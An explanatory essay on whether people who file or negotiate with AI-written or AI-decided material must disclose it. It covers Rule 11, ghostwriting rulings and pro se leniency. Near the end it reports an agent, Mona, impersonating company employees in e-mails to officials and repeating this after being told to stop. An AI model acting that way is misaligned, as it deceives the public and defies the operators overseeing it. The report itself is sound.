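# Disclosure duties when a person relays an AI's instructions to a court, an agency or a counterparty

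## What courts assume about the person who signs or speaks

People who bring lawsuits, apply to government agencies or negotiate contracts can now have an AI system write their submissions, and some let it decide what to submit. A disclosure duty requires them to tell the court, the agency or the other side about the AI's role. Most of the relevant American law is older than the technology. It developed around human helpers, especially lawyers who draft court papers for people who then file them as their own. Lawyers call this practice ghostwriting, and it has divided courts since the 1970s.

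In January 2024 Graciela Dela Torre settled a lawsuit against the insurer Nippon Life, which had stopped paying her disability benefits. Nippon paid her, and she gave up all further claims. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, but her lawyer told her the settlement ruled this out. According to the insurer's allegations, as recounted in *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026), she then uploaded the lawyer's correspondence to OpenAI's ChatGPT and asked whether she was being "gaslighted," and ChatGPT answered yes. She fired her lawyers and represented herself, as a "pro se litigant" in American terms or a "litigant in person" in English ones. With ChatGPT's help she filed 21 motions, eight notices and statements, and a subpoena. When the court refused to reopen the case, she used ChatGPT again to bring a new one, according to the complaint as reported in the ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing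 law without a license*.

Nippon Life (2026) sued OpenAI in March 2026 to recover what all this had cost. The case was still pending in October, when *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) described it, so the story above remains one side's account. The lawsuit concerns OpenAI's liability. A separate question, which a growing number of people face, is whether someone in Dela Torre's position must tell the judge or the opposing insurer that an AI wrote the motions.

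Kalish cites two studies that found AI-flagged writing in more than 18 percent of pro se filings, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts* reports that pro se cases brought by people other than prisoners grew from 11 to 16.8 percent of all federal civil cases over five years. *The New Pro Se* (2026) suggests a possible link between the two trends. Legal documents are hard to draft without training, and a tool that makes drafting easier may turn more grievances into lawsuits. The most important fact for disclosure is whether the litigant used a chatbot to tidy up her own argument or took the argument from the chatbot, and software that flags a filing's prose cannot determine that.

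### What a signature certifies

In federal civil cases, Rule 11(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every pleading, motion or other paper, or the party to sign it personally if she has no lawyer. The paper must also give the signer's address, e-mail address and telephone number. A court must strike an unsigned paper unless the filer promptly fixes the omission. The signer does not normally swear to a pleading, which needs an affidavit only if another rule or statute specifically requires one.

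Rule 11(b) gives the signature its weight. Anyone who presents a paper to the court, whether by signing it, filing it or arguing from it later, makes a set of representations "to the best of the person's knowledge, information, and belief," after an inquiry that is reasonable under the circumstances. They are:

- that the paper has no improper purpose, such as harassment or needless delay;
- that its legal arguments rest on existing law, or on a nonfrivolous case for changing it;
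- that its factual claims have evidence behind them, or (if the paper identifies them as such) probably will after further investigation;
- that its denials of the other side's facts fit the evidence, or rest reasonably on belief or a lack of information.

Nothing on this list concerns who composed the paper. The rule is about what the signer believes and what she did to find out.

*The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* (Richmond, 2025) traces the requirement to English equity courts in the time of Sir Thomas More, when a lawyer's signature confirmed only that a lawyer had examined the form of the document. The idea that the signer vouches for "good grounds" seems to have emerged in the 1800s. As Richmond explains, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989) that a signing lawyer cannot leave the checking to a colleague, because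 the signature represents that "he personally has applied his own judgment." In *Business Guides v. Chromatic* (1991), the Court held that Rule 11 also applies to parties who sign, even if they have lawyers. In that case, a company's president had signed an application for an emergency order before the company had made a reasonable inquiry.

A court that finds a violation may, but need not, impose a sanction, which may go no further than deterrence requires. The sanction can be a fine, payment of the other side's legal fees, or an order such as dismissal of the case. An opponent who asks for sanctions must first give the filer 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court may not make a represented party pay for a baseless legal argument, because legal arguments are the lawyer's responsibility. A pro se litigant has no such protection and can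 be ordered to pay even if she first learned of the argument from a chatbot.

### Generous reading for people without lawyers

Judges also read pro se litigants' papers more generously than lawyers' and forgive faults of form, a practice known as liberal construction. Its source is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Haines v. Kerner* (1972). An Illinois prison inmate sued without a lawyer over his solitary confinement, alleging among other things that sleeping on the cell floor had aggravated a foot injury and a circulatory ailment. The lower courts threw the case out, but the Supreme Court revived it, holding his complaint to "less stringent standards than formal pleadings drafted by lawyers."

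The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the point 35 years later in *Erickson v. Pardus* (2007). A Colorado prisoner with hepatitis C alleged that officials had endangered his life by cutting off his treatment. An appeals court had found his claims of harm too conclusory, meaning that he asserted harm without enough supporting facts. The Supreme Court disagreed. It repeated the formula from *Haines* and stressed that judges must liberally construe a "document filed pro se."

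"Drafted by lawyers" refers to who wrote the paper, and "filed pro se" to who files it. Neither prisoner's case depended on this difference, but it matters when a person files, under her own name, a polished brief she did not write.

The Supreme Court has never defined how generously courts must read pro se filings, and Pierga notes that courts still expect pro se litigants to follow the same procedural rules as lawyers. In practice, though, judges are often patient with mistakes too. In *Jones v. Kankakee County Sheriff's Department*, Judge Scudder (2026) wrote for the federal appeals court in Chicago that about 60 percent of its recent cases involve at least one pro se party. He explained that most of the time the court moves past their misstatements unless something points to knowing falsehood or an intent to mislead. This patience is meant for an untrained person who does her "best with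 the resources available," and until recently those resources rarely included anything that could write like a lawyer.

### Duties that come with a law license

Besides Rule 11, lawyers are bound by their state's version of the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the American Bar Association (ABA) publishes. Model Rule 3.3 sets out the duty of candor, which forbids a lawyer to make false statements to a court or mislead it. Model Rule 8.4(c) covers any "conduct involving dishonesty, fraud, deceit or misrepresentation," in court or out of it. Goldschmidt (2018) points out in *Ghosting* that the duty of candor expressly applies only to "advocates" before the court, so it is debatable whether it binds a lawyer who drafts a paper but never appears, though Rule 8.4(c) isn't limited to advocates. A lawyer who breaks either rule risks her license, which is a large part of why judges feel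 able to rely on what lawyers tell them.

Under the ABA's 2024 guidance on AI, Formal Opinion 512, lawyers must understand the risks of the systems they use, keep client information confidential and carefully review the output. Pierga notes that the guidance does not apply to people who represent themselves. These pro se litigants also have no law license to lose. They are still subject to Rule 11, and judges can punish them for false statements, but judges admit that the standard is lower in practice. In *Jones*, Judge Scudder remarked that the court's reaction to invented quotations in a pro se brief "may have been quite different" if a lawyer had filed them.

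Unauthorized practice of law means doing a lawyer's work for other people without a license, and the Illinois definition that Nippon Life relies on includes preparing court papers and giving legal advice. People may act for themselves, so in the Dela Torre dispute the accusation is against OpenAI. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*. A court that discovers a ghostwriting lawyer can refer that lawyer to the bar, but if OpenAI is right, Dela Torre is the only person behind the motions and there is no one to subject to professional discipline.

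### Who wants to know, and why

A judge needs accurate papers and control of the proceedings, and the need for control can make a helper's identity matter even if the papers contain no errors. In an early ruling against ghostwriting, which Goldschmidt quotes, the court wanted to know which lawyers were involved "so that we can proceed properly." Similarly, in New York in March 2025, a man representing himself on appeal played a video in which a human-looking, AI-generated avatar began to argue his case. The judges stopped it at once and, as Pierga reports, berated him for not having told them beforehand. The avatar had barely begun its opening remarks, so the judges were almost certainly not objecting to the quality of its legal argument.

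Rule 11 does not apply to submissions to government agencies, and much of what agencies handle is not a dispute between two sides. An agency decides whether a particular person should get a permit or a benefit, or it invites the public to comment on a proposed rule. Either way, it needs to know who is applying or commenting. If a real applicant's answers are true, it does little harm for an AI to phrase them. But an application on behalf of someone who does not exist is a serious problem, and so are thousands of comments that seem to come from different people but all come from one.

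A counterparty, the other side in a lawsuit or negotiation, wants to know who makes the decisions and whose promises it can rely on. Nippon Life had paid for a final settlement, and it alleges that it then spent significant time and legal fees on claims it thought were closed. Disclosure alone would have saved little of either, because Nippon would have had to respond to the 21 motions even if each had carried a note that ChatGPT drafted it. Knowing about ChatGPT's role might have been more useful earlier, for instance if the insurer had been weighing a further offer and wondering who was advising Dela Torre on whether to take it.

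### Disclosure and certification

Courts that worry about AI in filings can ask for disclosure or certification. Disclosure means telling the court or the other side that an AI was used, and sometimes which one and how. Certification is the signer's statement that she has checked the content. Rule 11 is a certification rule, so a litigant can comply with it fully without mentioning AI. A litigant can also disclose that ChatGPT wrote a brief without having read any of the cases it cites.

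Some courts require only certification. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia, in a notice for pro se parties titled *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, urges caution with tools such as ChatGPT, reprints Rule 11(b) and mentions dismissal as a possible sanction, but does not ask anyone to report using AI. Other courts require a statement about AI use, and Pierga reports that some have banned AI altogether.

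In *Jones*, the judges had to rule without a disclosure they could trust. Solomon Jones, who was suing local authorities in Illinois over a series of arrests, filed a reply brief attributing quotations to two real cases that do not contain them. When ordered to explain, he denied having used AI and said that such mistakes "happen all of the time." The judges doubted him because the brief was too cleanly formatted, and its prose and citations looked unlike what they usually see from people without lawyers. But they had no reason to think the errors were intentional, so they saw no need to decide whether he had used AI, and they did not sanction him. Pierga mentions penalties against other pro se litigants for similar errors, $10,000 in Missouri and $2,900 in Michigan, which were also for false content. If accuracy is the only concern, a court can often do without knowing who or what wrote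 the brief.

One weakness of certification is that it assumes the signer can check the filing. The judges in *Jones* had no reason to believe that Jones had the training or the resources to verify legal citations. A person in that situation can read an AI's brief in full, find it convincing and sign it in good faith, and the court learns very little from the signature. Judge Scudder wrote that all litigants must "read their filings and take reasonable care" to avoid misrepresentations, and that the inquiry is "different" for those without lawyers, but he did not say how.

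## The difference between using an AI and relaying its decisions

How much a signature tells a court depends on how much of the deciding the signer did. People who use an AI in a dispute leave different amounts of that work to it, and four grades cover most of the range:

- Polishing: the person writes the text, and the AI corrects or shortens it.
- Drafting: the person decides what to say, and the AI writes it to her instructions.
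- Advising: the AI recommends what to do, and the person weighs the recommendation and chooses.
- Deciding: the AI chooses what to do, and the person passes its choices on with little or no judgment of her own.

A person in the deciding grade, where the AI makes the decision and she passes it on, is a relay. She is also a front if the court, agency or other side does not know about the arrangement. The grade applies to each decision, not to the whole case, so the same person can use an AI to polish one letter and then relay its decision in the next.

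### One tenant, four grades

Lena, an invented example, rents an apartment in an American city. Her heating failed in January, and the landlord took seven weeks to repair it. She withheld two months' rent, $3,000 in all. The landlord has sued to evict her and collect the money, but he offers to forgive the debt if she moves out by the end of June. Lena has no lawyer, and she must file an answer, the paper in which a defendant responds to a lawsuit.

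If Lena only wants her writing polished, she writes two pages about the cold apartment, says she wants to stay, and asks a chatbot to fix the grammar. Every fact and request in the corrected text comes from her draft.

For drafting, Lena tells the chatbot that she refuses the offer, wants to stay and will pay for the weeks when the heating worked. The chatbot produces an answer in numbered paragraphs. It adds a defense she had never heard of, recognized in many states, that a tenant may owe less rent for a home that is not fit to live in. Lena reads the draft, corrects the date the heating failed, and files it. The line between drafting and advising is already a little blurred here, because the chatbot chose the legal argument.

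Lena uses the chatbot as an adviser when she describes her situation and asks what she should do. It lists three options (take the offer, bargain for more time, or fight the eviction) and recommends fighting. She asks what happens if she loses, and it answers that an eviction judgment could make it harder to rent elsewhere. She talks it over with her sister and decides to fight, though another tenant given the same advice might have moved out.

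In the deciding grade, Lena gives an AI agent access to her e-mail and her electronic filing account and tells it to handle the case. The agent turns down the landlord's offer, files a counterclaim and requests a later hearing date. Lena taps "approve" when a prompt appears on her phone. When the landlord calls with a better offer, she types his words into the app and reads him the reply. She doesn't learn about the counterclaim until the hearing.

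The answer that reaches the court could be almost word for word the same in the last three versions.

### Telling the grades apart

Five questions help to place a case. The table gives the answers for Lena.

| | Polishing | Drafting | Advising | Deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the aim? | Lena | Lena | Lena, after hearing the AI's view | Lena, in outline at most |
| Who chose the steps? | Lena | Mostly Lena | Lena, from the AI's options | The AI |
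| Did she read and understand the paper? | Yes | Yes, apart from some of the law | Yes, apart from some of the law | No |
| Could she refuse? | Yes | Yes | Yes | In form only |
| Could she answer a judge's questions alone? | Yes | On the facts and what she wants | On the facts and her reasons | Only on what happened in the apartment |

The aim is the weakest of these tests because almost everyone who hands a dispute to an AI has one, if only to win. Lena wanted to keep her home in all four versions. The choice of steps matters more because courts and landlords mostly have to respond to steps, such as a motion, a refusal or a request for delay.

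An "approve" button is enough to give Lena a formal veto, but she can use it sensibly only if she knows what she is approving and has some basis for preferring something else. She needs to read the paper, though people can read a legal argument carefully and still be unable to tell whether it is sound. A fair test would therefore require Lena to understand the paper's requests and factual claims, but not to know the case law.

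A judge can apply the last test on the spot by asking Lena why she filed the counterclaim. Her answer is evidence but not proof, because a nervous litigant may fail to explain a paper she wrote herself, and someone relaying an AI's decisions may have rehearsed an explanation.

Lena is a relay when the agent makes the decision, regardless of who writes the message. If it tells her to reject the offer and she writes the e-mail herself, she is still a relay. In the drafting version, she was only using the chatbot, because she made the decisions even though it wrote nearly every sentence.

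Real cases tend to be harder to classify, mostly because outsiders see only the filings. Amr Abouelmagd and his ex-wife took a child-custody dispute from a federal court in Brooklyn to the U.S. Supreme Court without lawyers, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor ruled in his favor in December 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026), he relied on advice from friends and court clerks and used ChatGPT to help write his many motions and objections, which sounds like drafting. Best Law Firms' *Chatbots Open a Legal Can of Worms Over Liability, Ethics and Procedure* recounts that ChatGPT's responses allegedly encouraged Dela Torre to fire her lawyers, which looks more like advising or deciding.

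An English service, JustClaim, builds some of the tests into its procedure. A person names her debtor to an AI assistant and explains the debt. The assistant collects missing details, such as the defendant's address, and prepares a claim for the county court. The person then follows a link, reads the claim in plain English, signs a statement of truth (a declaration that the facts in it are true) and pays the fees. The company stresses that the assistant never signs anything. A claimant who already meant to sue and reads the page properly falls in the drafting grade. One who asked the assistant what to do about an unpaid invoice and then clicked through to the payment screen is close to being a relay, though the court receives the same form from both.

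The difference may become clear at the hearing. In another English case, a freelancer used Garfield AI, a regulated law firm that provides its services through AI, to write letters to a client who owed her fees and then to start proceedings. The Law Society of Ireland's *First litigation win for AI law firm* (2026) reports that she won £7,000 at Wandsworth County Court. But the hearing took three hours, and Lawyers Weekly's *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first* quotes the view that advocacy at trial remained "a fundamentally human exercise."

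### Others who carry someone else's decisions

People relayed other people's decisions long before AI, and courts rarely objected. A court interpreter, for example, doesn't decide what to say. But everyone in the room can see this, and the witness whose words she translates is sitting beside her, where he can be questioned and punished for lying. Lena's landlord hears her voice and assumes that he is negotiating with her. Even if she told him about the AI agent, he could not put it under oath.

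A secretary who types and sends a letter is also carrying out someone else's decision, but the employer signs the letter and is responsible for it. When Lena does the clerical work for a decision her AI agent has made, she signs the document and is responsible for it herself.

The hardest comparison is with a client who always follows her lawyer's advice. She may understand her case no better than Lena understands hers, yet nobody calls her a front. This is partly because her lawyer is normally named on the papers. He can also lose his license, and Model Rule 1.2 requires him to leave some decisions to her, including whether to settle. He therefore has to bring her the landlord's offer and may not reject it himself. An AI agent can be set up to do the same, but no professional rule requires it. Much of this reassurance disappears if the lawyer stays hidden, which is why ghostwriting is the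 closest precedent for a hidden AI.

A company officer who signs a contract because the board voted for it may have had no say in the decision, and may even have argued against it. But the other side knows it is dealing with a company, the contract binds the company, and the directors are people a court can question about the vote. An officer who quietly signed whatever an AI recommended, without a board decision, would be relaying the AI's decisions, as Lena does.

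Deference alone, then, does not make someone a relay in the troublesome sense. In all four older arrangements, a person who made the decision can be found and made to answer for it. With Lena's agent there is no such person, and Lena cannot answer for the decision herself because she does not know why the agent acted as it did.

### Lawyers who sign a bot's work unread

Licensed lawyers can also relay an AI's decisions. *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (Bloomberg Law, 2026), by the American litigators Jodi Swick and Jarrett Ganer, describes opposing lawyers who appear to have stopped making their own decisions. Swick and Ganer call their papers "the work of a bot concealed by a bar number." One lawyer filed a brief that cited real case law but referred to a lawyer's declaration that did not exist and drew arguments from a confidential memo to the client. Another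 sued one of Swick and Ganer's clients for breach of contract and quoted provisions that were not in the contract. A third sent a proposed agreement on procedure that lacked the details the judge required, shortly after the two sides had discussed that problem.

They infer AI use from their litigation opponents' filings, and they report no admission by any of the lawyers. Lawyers also wrote careless briefs before 2022. Still, their central point holds. A court can look up whether a cited case exists, but proving that the lawyer contributed nothing is much harder.

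A lawyer who signs such a brief without reading it is relaying the AI's decisions, even though he is licensed. He does no better than Lena on most of the tests, because the AI chose the steps, he has not read the brief, and he could not defend it if a judge asked. He differs from her in his power to refuse, since he has the training to judge the draft and did not use it, whereas Lena might read every line and still be unable to judge it. This makes his conduct worse but also easier for the law to handle. Under the Supreme Court's reading of Rule 11 in *Pavelic*, his signature already means that he applied his own judgment, so he has broken the rule even if every citation is correct. The court can sanction him and refer him to the bar, but it has no reliable way to find out that he did not read the brief.

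### Whether listeners can tell

The best-known experiments, which are more than a decade old, suggest that people often don't notice when someone in front of them is speaking for a machine, so judges and landlords may not notice either.

In the late 1970s the psychologist Stanley Milgram had people hold conversations while repeating word for word what someone else told them through a hidden earpiece. He called the pairs "cyranoids," after Cyrano de Bergerac, the character who gives a friend the words to woo a woman. In one test, teachers interviewed 11- and 12-year-old children who were repeating Milgram's words, and none of the teachers noticed. Corti and Gillespie (2015), in *A truly human interface*, replaced the hidden person with a chatbot. They called a person who speaks words chosen by a program an "echoborg."

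Three studies at the London School of Economics each used ten-minute conversations. In the first, 41 people talked to a chatbot called Cleverbot and a human at the same time, and had to say which was which. All 21 who read the replies on a screen got it right, as did 18 of the 20 who heard both sets of replies from two women sitting in front of them. That difference is small enough to be chance. The chatbot seemed more human when a woman spoke its replies, scoring 4.05 out of 10 for human-likeness, compared with 2.14 on the screen.

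In the second study, 58 people who knew that a chatbot might be involved had to decide whether their partner was passing on a chatbot's words or was a person pretending to be a chatbot. The words always came from a chatbot. Of the 30 people who read the replies, 11 believed a person was pretending, compared with 22 of the 28 who heard the replies from a person sitting across from them.

The third study comes closest to Lena's call with her landlord, because the researchers told the 41 participants only that they would be chatting with a stranger. The participants spoke aloud, and a researcher in the next room typed their words into one of three chatbots. In the face-to-face version, the researcher then read the chatbot's reply into the earpiece of a speaker, who repeated it to the participant. Afterwards, 14 of the 21 participants who had read the replies on a screen said they felt they had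 been talking to a machine, compared with 3 of the 20 who had met the speaker in person.

Fifteen of those 20, however, wrongly suspected that the speaker was acting or following a script, and the 20 as a group felt less comfortable than the people at the screens. The chatbots of the time easily lost track of the conversation, and replies took four to six seconds on average in the conversations that the researchers timed. A later article on the same research, *The Body That Speaks*, attributes the oddness of these conversations to the chatbot rather than the method.

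These were small groups in a university laboratory, and participants in a psychology study may be quick to suspect a trick. The chatbots are also outdated. This is a prediction, but a repeat today would probably fool more people, because a current model would make few of the mistakes that exposed the chatbots.

More recent work covers related situations. *LLAMAPIE* (2025) presents an AI assistant that follows a live conversation and gives its wearer short, discreet guidance through an earbud. Its developers assume that everyone present has consented, and they note that a visible earbud could serve as a warning. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), people talked to an AI agent with a synthetic face and voice. Of these participants, 80.5 percent said they realized within ten seconds that it was an AI, and only 1 percent said they never did. They most often mentioned unnatural movement,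 tone of voice and facial expression as cues. These cues would be absent if a person relayed the AI's words, since the face and voice would be real.

### AI agents that engage people

Lena's agent has to be good enough to run a case. The nonprofit METR rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the same tasks took human testers. On its original chart, that length doubled every four months. In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds tasks that would take people far longer, and some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

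The models are weaker at judgment than at coding, though. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. Whether Lena should give up her apartment for $3,000 is also a question of judgment, so the decision she relays may be poor even if the paperwork is competent.

In Lena's case, a person recruits an agent. Cases in which an agent recruits people have attracted more publicity, but the evidence for them is mixed.

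RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for tasks in the physical world, such as making deliveries or attending events. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* described it as probably a joke. An Ars Technica reporter earned nothing in two days on the site (*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026). On February 20 the homepage advertised 12,049 "bounties," or paid tasks, but *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) found only 303 active listings. The larger number seems to have included every worker slot the site had ever offered.

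*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) gives a more careful count, based on 779 task listings as they stood on May 31, all but one from RentAHuman. The sites labeled the requester as human in 676 listings and as an agent or bot in 72. Those 72 appeared under only 20 names, and the labels come from the users or the platforms, so they do not prove that any AI was acting on its own. More than half of the 779 had already been cancelled. In nearly a third, the requester asked the worker to prove their identity, though the worker might not be able to tell whether the requester was a person. RentAHuman's profile at the startup investor Y Combinator now describes uses such as collecting data for robotics companies and helping to run an AI-managed laundromat. RentAHuman is a real marketplace, but the claim that AI agents are its main customers was publicity.

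The evidence is firmer for the shops run by the San Francisco company Andon Labs, although much of it comes from the company. Andon Labs leased a store in San Francisco and left its agent, Luna, to run it. According to the company's account in Blooloop, Luna posted job listings, interviewed applicants by phone and chose the staff. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the two full-time workers are legally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay. In April 2026 the company opened a café in Stockholm. AP's *The barista is human* (2026) reports that human baristas made the coffee there, while an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, oversaw almost everything else. These are experiments that also bring Andon Labs good publicity, but the agents did select real people for real jobs, and the legal employer was always a company.

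None of these agents sued anyone in its own name, and claims that go through JustClaim have a human claimant. Mona's dealings with Swedish officials came closest to Lena's situation. Mona applied for an outdoor seating permit through a police website that did not require BankID, Sweden's electronic identity system. The application included a sketch of a street that Mona had never seen, and the police sent it back for revision, according to an Andon Labs post quoted by Willison (2026). Willison, a software developer, objects that such experiments waste the time of people who never agreed to take part.

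Mona also e-mailed the alcohol licensing department under an Andon Labs employee's name, reasoning that officials would reply faster to a human. After the company told it to stop, it did the same thing under another employee's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Those employees were not relays, since they passed nothing on. But the episode suggests two practical reasons to have a person act on an agent's behalf. Some systems demand proof of a human identity, and officials may respond better to a human name.

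## The split among courts over ghostwritten filings

Lawyers were ghostwriting court papers for pro se litigants long before AI agents had reason to file under a person's name. American judges still disagree about whether such ghostwriting by lawyers is a service to people who cannot afford full representation or a fraud on the court.

Judges who object to ghostwriting give three reasons, often in the same opinion. A litigant with secret help may receive leniency meant for people who have no help. A lawyer who does not sign the papers escapes responsibility for them. Finally, not disclosing the lawyer's help deceives the court. This last objection is the most serious because it is an accusation of dishonesty.

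### Rulings against hidden lawyers

Each federal appeals court covers a group of states called a circuit. The usual starting point on ghostwritten filings is *Ellis v. State of Maine* (1971), from the First Circuit, which covers most of New England. Lloyd Ellis had pleaded guilty in a Maine court and wanted the federal courts to review his conviction. The judges denied his request for a free transcript and a lawyer because he had not shown that his case had any merit.

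Chief Judge Aldrich then added a comment "not for this case, but with an eye to the future." Prisoners were telling the court that they knew no law and then filing briefs that someone with legal knowledge had plainly written. Aldrich feared that lawyers were writing these briefs and leaving them unsigned so that they never had to vouch for the contents. He wrote that a lawyer who prepared any substantial part of a brief must sign it. He did not mind help from a "jailhouse lawyer," a fellow prisoner who has picked up some law. The court never found out who had written Ellis's brief, and the comment had no effect on his case, but later courts cite it as a requirement.

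The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado gave the fullest early statement of the objection in *Johnson v. Bd. of County Com'rs County of Fremont* (1994). Four women who had worked for a county sheriff, Bob Cheek, accused him of sexual harassment and sued him and the county. A lawyer defended Cheek in his official capacity, but Cheek filed his own papers as a pro se litigant on the claims against him personally. At a hearing, he confirmed that the county attorney, Brenda Jackson, had drafted them. Jackson also represented his fellow defendants, the county commissioners.

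Judge Kane found all three faults in the ghostwriting. He said that the court would read Cheek's papers generously while holding the women's to a stricter standard, that Jackson had avoided the duties Rule 11 places on lawyers, and that this evasion was "ipso facto lacking in candor." He also objected to a lawyer guiding a case "with an unseen hand." He imposed no sanctions because the precedents were unclear, but he published the opinion as a warning that ghostwriting could in future count as contempt of court.

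Two more federal trial courts took up the question in 1997. In *Laremont-Lopez v. Southeastern Tidewater Opportunity Center* (1997), before the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, four people had filed separate lawsuits within about three months, each signing the complaint as a pro se litigant. Information the clerk's office received and the content of some documents suggested that one local law firm had written all four complaints. The court called this a misrepresentation. It also objected that a ghostwriter can stop working on a case without the court's permission, which a lawyer who has formally appeared needs in order to withdraw (quoted in Bhojani, 2012, *Attorney Ghostwriting for Pro Se Litigants*).

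In *Wesley v. Don Stein Buick, Inc.* (1997), Rhonda Wesley sued a car dealership and several other defendants in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas. They asked the court to dismiss the case. She filed a well-drafted response and asked the judge to read it generously because she had no lawyer. The defendants doubted that she had written it alone, and the magistrate judge granted their motion to make her disclose whether she had received legal help with her papers. Most ghostwriting disputes concern what the lawyer owed the court, but this order put a duty to disclose on the litigant.

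*Delso* (2007), from the federal trial court in New Jersey, involved more demanding work, a motion asking the court to decide the case without a trial. Bhojani lists it among the rulings that forbid lawyers to write for pro se litigants without disclosure. The court ruled in March, two months before the American Bar Association changed its position.

The Tenth Circuit's *Duran v. Carris* (2001) has the most authority of the rulings on this side because an appeals court made the rule part of its holding. Arthur Duran had fought a New Mexico developer over a boundary in two state lawsuits, then brought the dispute to federal court as a racketeering claim. He lost and appealed without a lawyer. The developer told the appeals court that Duran's former lawyer, Harry Snow, had written the appeal brief. Snow answered that he had helped at a much reduced fee, apparently offering this as a point in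 his favor.

The judges found "a misrepresentation to this court by litigant and attorney." They held that a lawyer who takes part in drafting an appeal brief has helped substantially and must sign it. They compared a ghostwritten brief to anonymous testimony, which no court would accept, but they only admonished Snow and threatened sanctions if he did it again. Duran lost his appeal because his racketeering claim was weak, not because of the brief. The judges also conceded that help with drafting, especially in a trial court, does not end all leniency toward a person who otherwise represents herself.

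Goldschmidt counted 179 opinions that discuss ghostwriting, the latest from 2016. Judges opposed it in 53 percent of them, had reservations in 8 percent, took no position in 36 percent, and accepted it in some form in about 4 percent. The count probably overstates judges' hostility, because a judge who does not mind ghostwriting has little reason to write about it. More than half of the opinions imposed no sanction.

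### Rulings that tolerate silence

The ABA once shared some of these objections. In 1978 its ethics committee disapproved of lawyers giving extensive secret help to someone who appeared to have none, though it allowed them to draft a pleading. The committee reversed itself in May 2007, concluding in Formal Opinion 07-446 that a lawyer may help pro se litigants write their papers without disclosing the help or making sure that the litigants do. ABA opinions do not bind courts, but state bars often follow them.

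The opinion soon influenced a federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, in *In re Fengling Liu* (2011), a New York disciplinary case. Liu, a lawyer, had written petitions for review of government decisions, and her clients had filed them pro se. A committee of the court found that she had violated her duty of candor. She said she had mainly wanted to keep her clients from missing a 30-day deadline.

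The judges rejected that finding. The Second Circuit had no rule or precedent on ghostwriting, and several ethics opinions allowed it, so Liu could not have known of any general duty to disclose. The petitions were simple and unlikely to confuse anyone, and the judges saw no sign that she wanted an unfair advantage. They cleared her of blame for the ghostwriting without endorsing the practice in general, and they recommended that the court consider a rule on it. They publicly reprimanded her for other misconduct, which included letting clients' cases lapse.

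The Eleventh Circuit's *In re John William Hood, Jr* (2013), also known as *Torrens v. Hood*, is narrower still. Hood was about to lose his business premises in Florida to foreclosure. He paid the Torrens Law Firm $1,000 to fight it. That day, one day before the planned sale, a courier filed a bankruptcy petition in his name, which would normally halt the sale. The firm said its secretary had filled in the blanks on a standard form from Hood's spoken answers. When an important client heard about the bankruptcy, Hood claimed he had known nothing about it. The bankruptcy judge did not believe him, but still decided that the lawyers had committed fraud by ghostwriting the petition, and suspended one of them for six months.

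The appeals court reversed. Florida's rules require the words "Prepared with the assistance of counsel" on papers that a lawyer drafts for a pro se litigant, but the judges held that filling in a form is not drafting. Hood could have completed the form himself in the same way, and the bankruptcy judge had not found any false information on it. The judges limited the ruling to these facts and contrasted the form with a legal brief, which takes far more preparation. An AI service that asks a person questions and types the answers into an official form does much the same work as the secretary.

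The Rhode Island Supreme Court ruled against undisclosed ghostwriting in *FIA Card Services v. Pichette* (2015), although it set aside the sanctions that lower-court judges had imposed on the lawyers. It held that in future a lawyer who helps a pro se litigant write court papers must sign them and state on them the nature and extent of the help. The lawyer may add that the signature covers only that document.

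### Which view prevails where

In the Tenth Circuit, which includes New Mexico, Colorado, Wyoming and Kansas, *Duran* requires lawyers to sign appeal briefs they ghostwrite. The First Circuit's objection to ghostwriting in *Ellis* is influential but was not part of the court's holding. In the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, *Liu* protects a lawyer who ghostwrites a simple filing in good faith, but leaves open whether the same would apply to a long, contested brief.

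Federal trial courts in the Eleventh Circuit did not become more tolerant of ghostwriting after *Hood*. In *Belle v. McCarthy*, a 2020 Georgia case, the court treated *Hood* as a ruling about forms and quoted the older condemnations of ghostwritten briefs. It also cited a 2017 decision in which another Georgia court referred to its own "emphatic condemnation" of the practice. In a later order, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas acknowledged that the Kansas ethics rules do not expressly forbid undisclosed ghostwriting, but noted that the state bar disagrees with the ABA and that the court itself had disapproved of the practice in *Wesley*.

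State courts and bar committees have been more accepting of ghostwriting, though many want at least a note that a lawyer helped. A state bar can therefore permit ghostwriting that the federal court in the same city may punish. McGuireWoods, a law firm that publishes summaries of ethics opinions, reports one in which a committee found no ethical duty to disclose but warned lawyers that *Laremont-Lopez* had put them "on notice" that some courts might forbid ghostwriting anyway.

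### What the deception argument has to prove

The condemning courts tend to assert that silence deceives them without explaining how. The argument needs four premises:

1. The court believes that the litigant had no help.
2. The belief is false.
3. The belief matters to something the court decides.
4. The person who kept silent caused the belief.

If any of these conditions is not met, nobody has deceived the court. A judge who guesses wrong without anyone's encouragement is only mistaken, and a false belief that affects no decision does no harm in the case.

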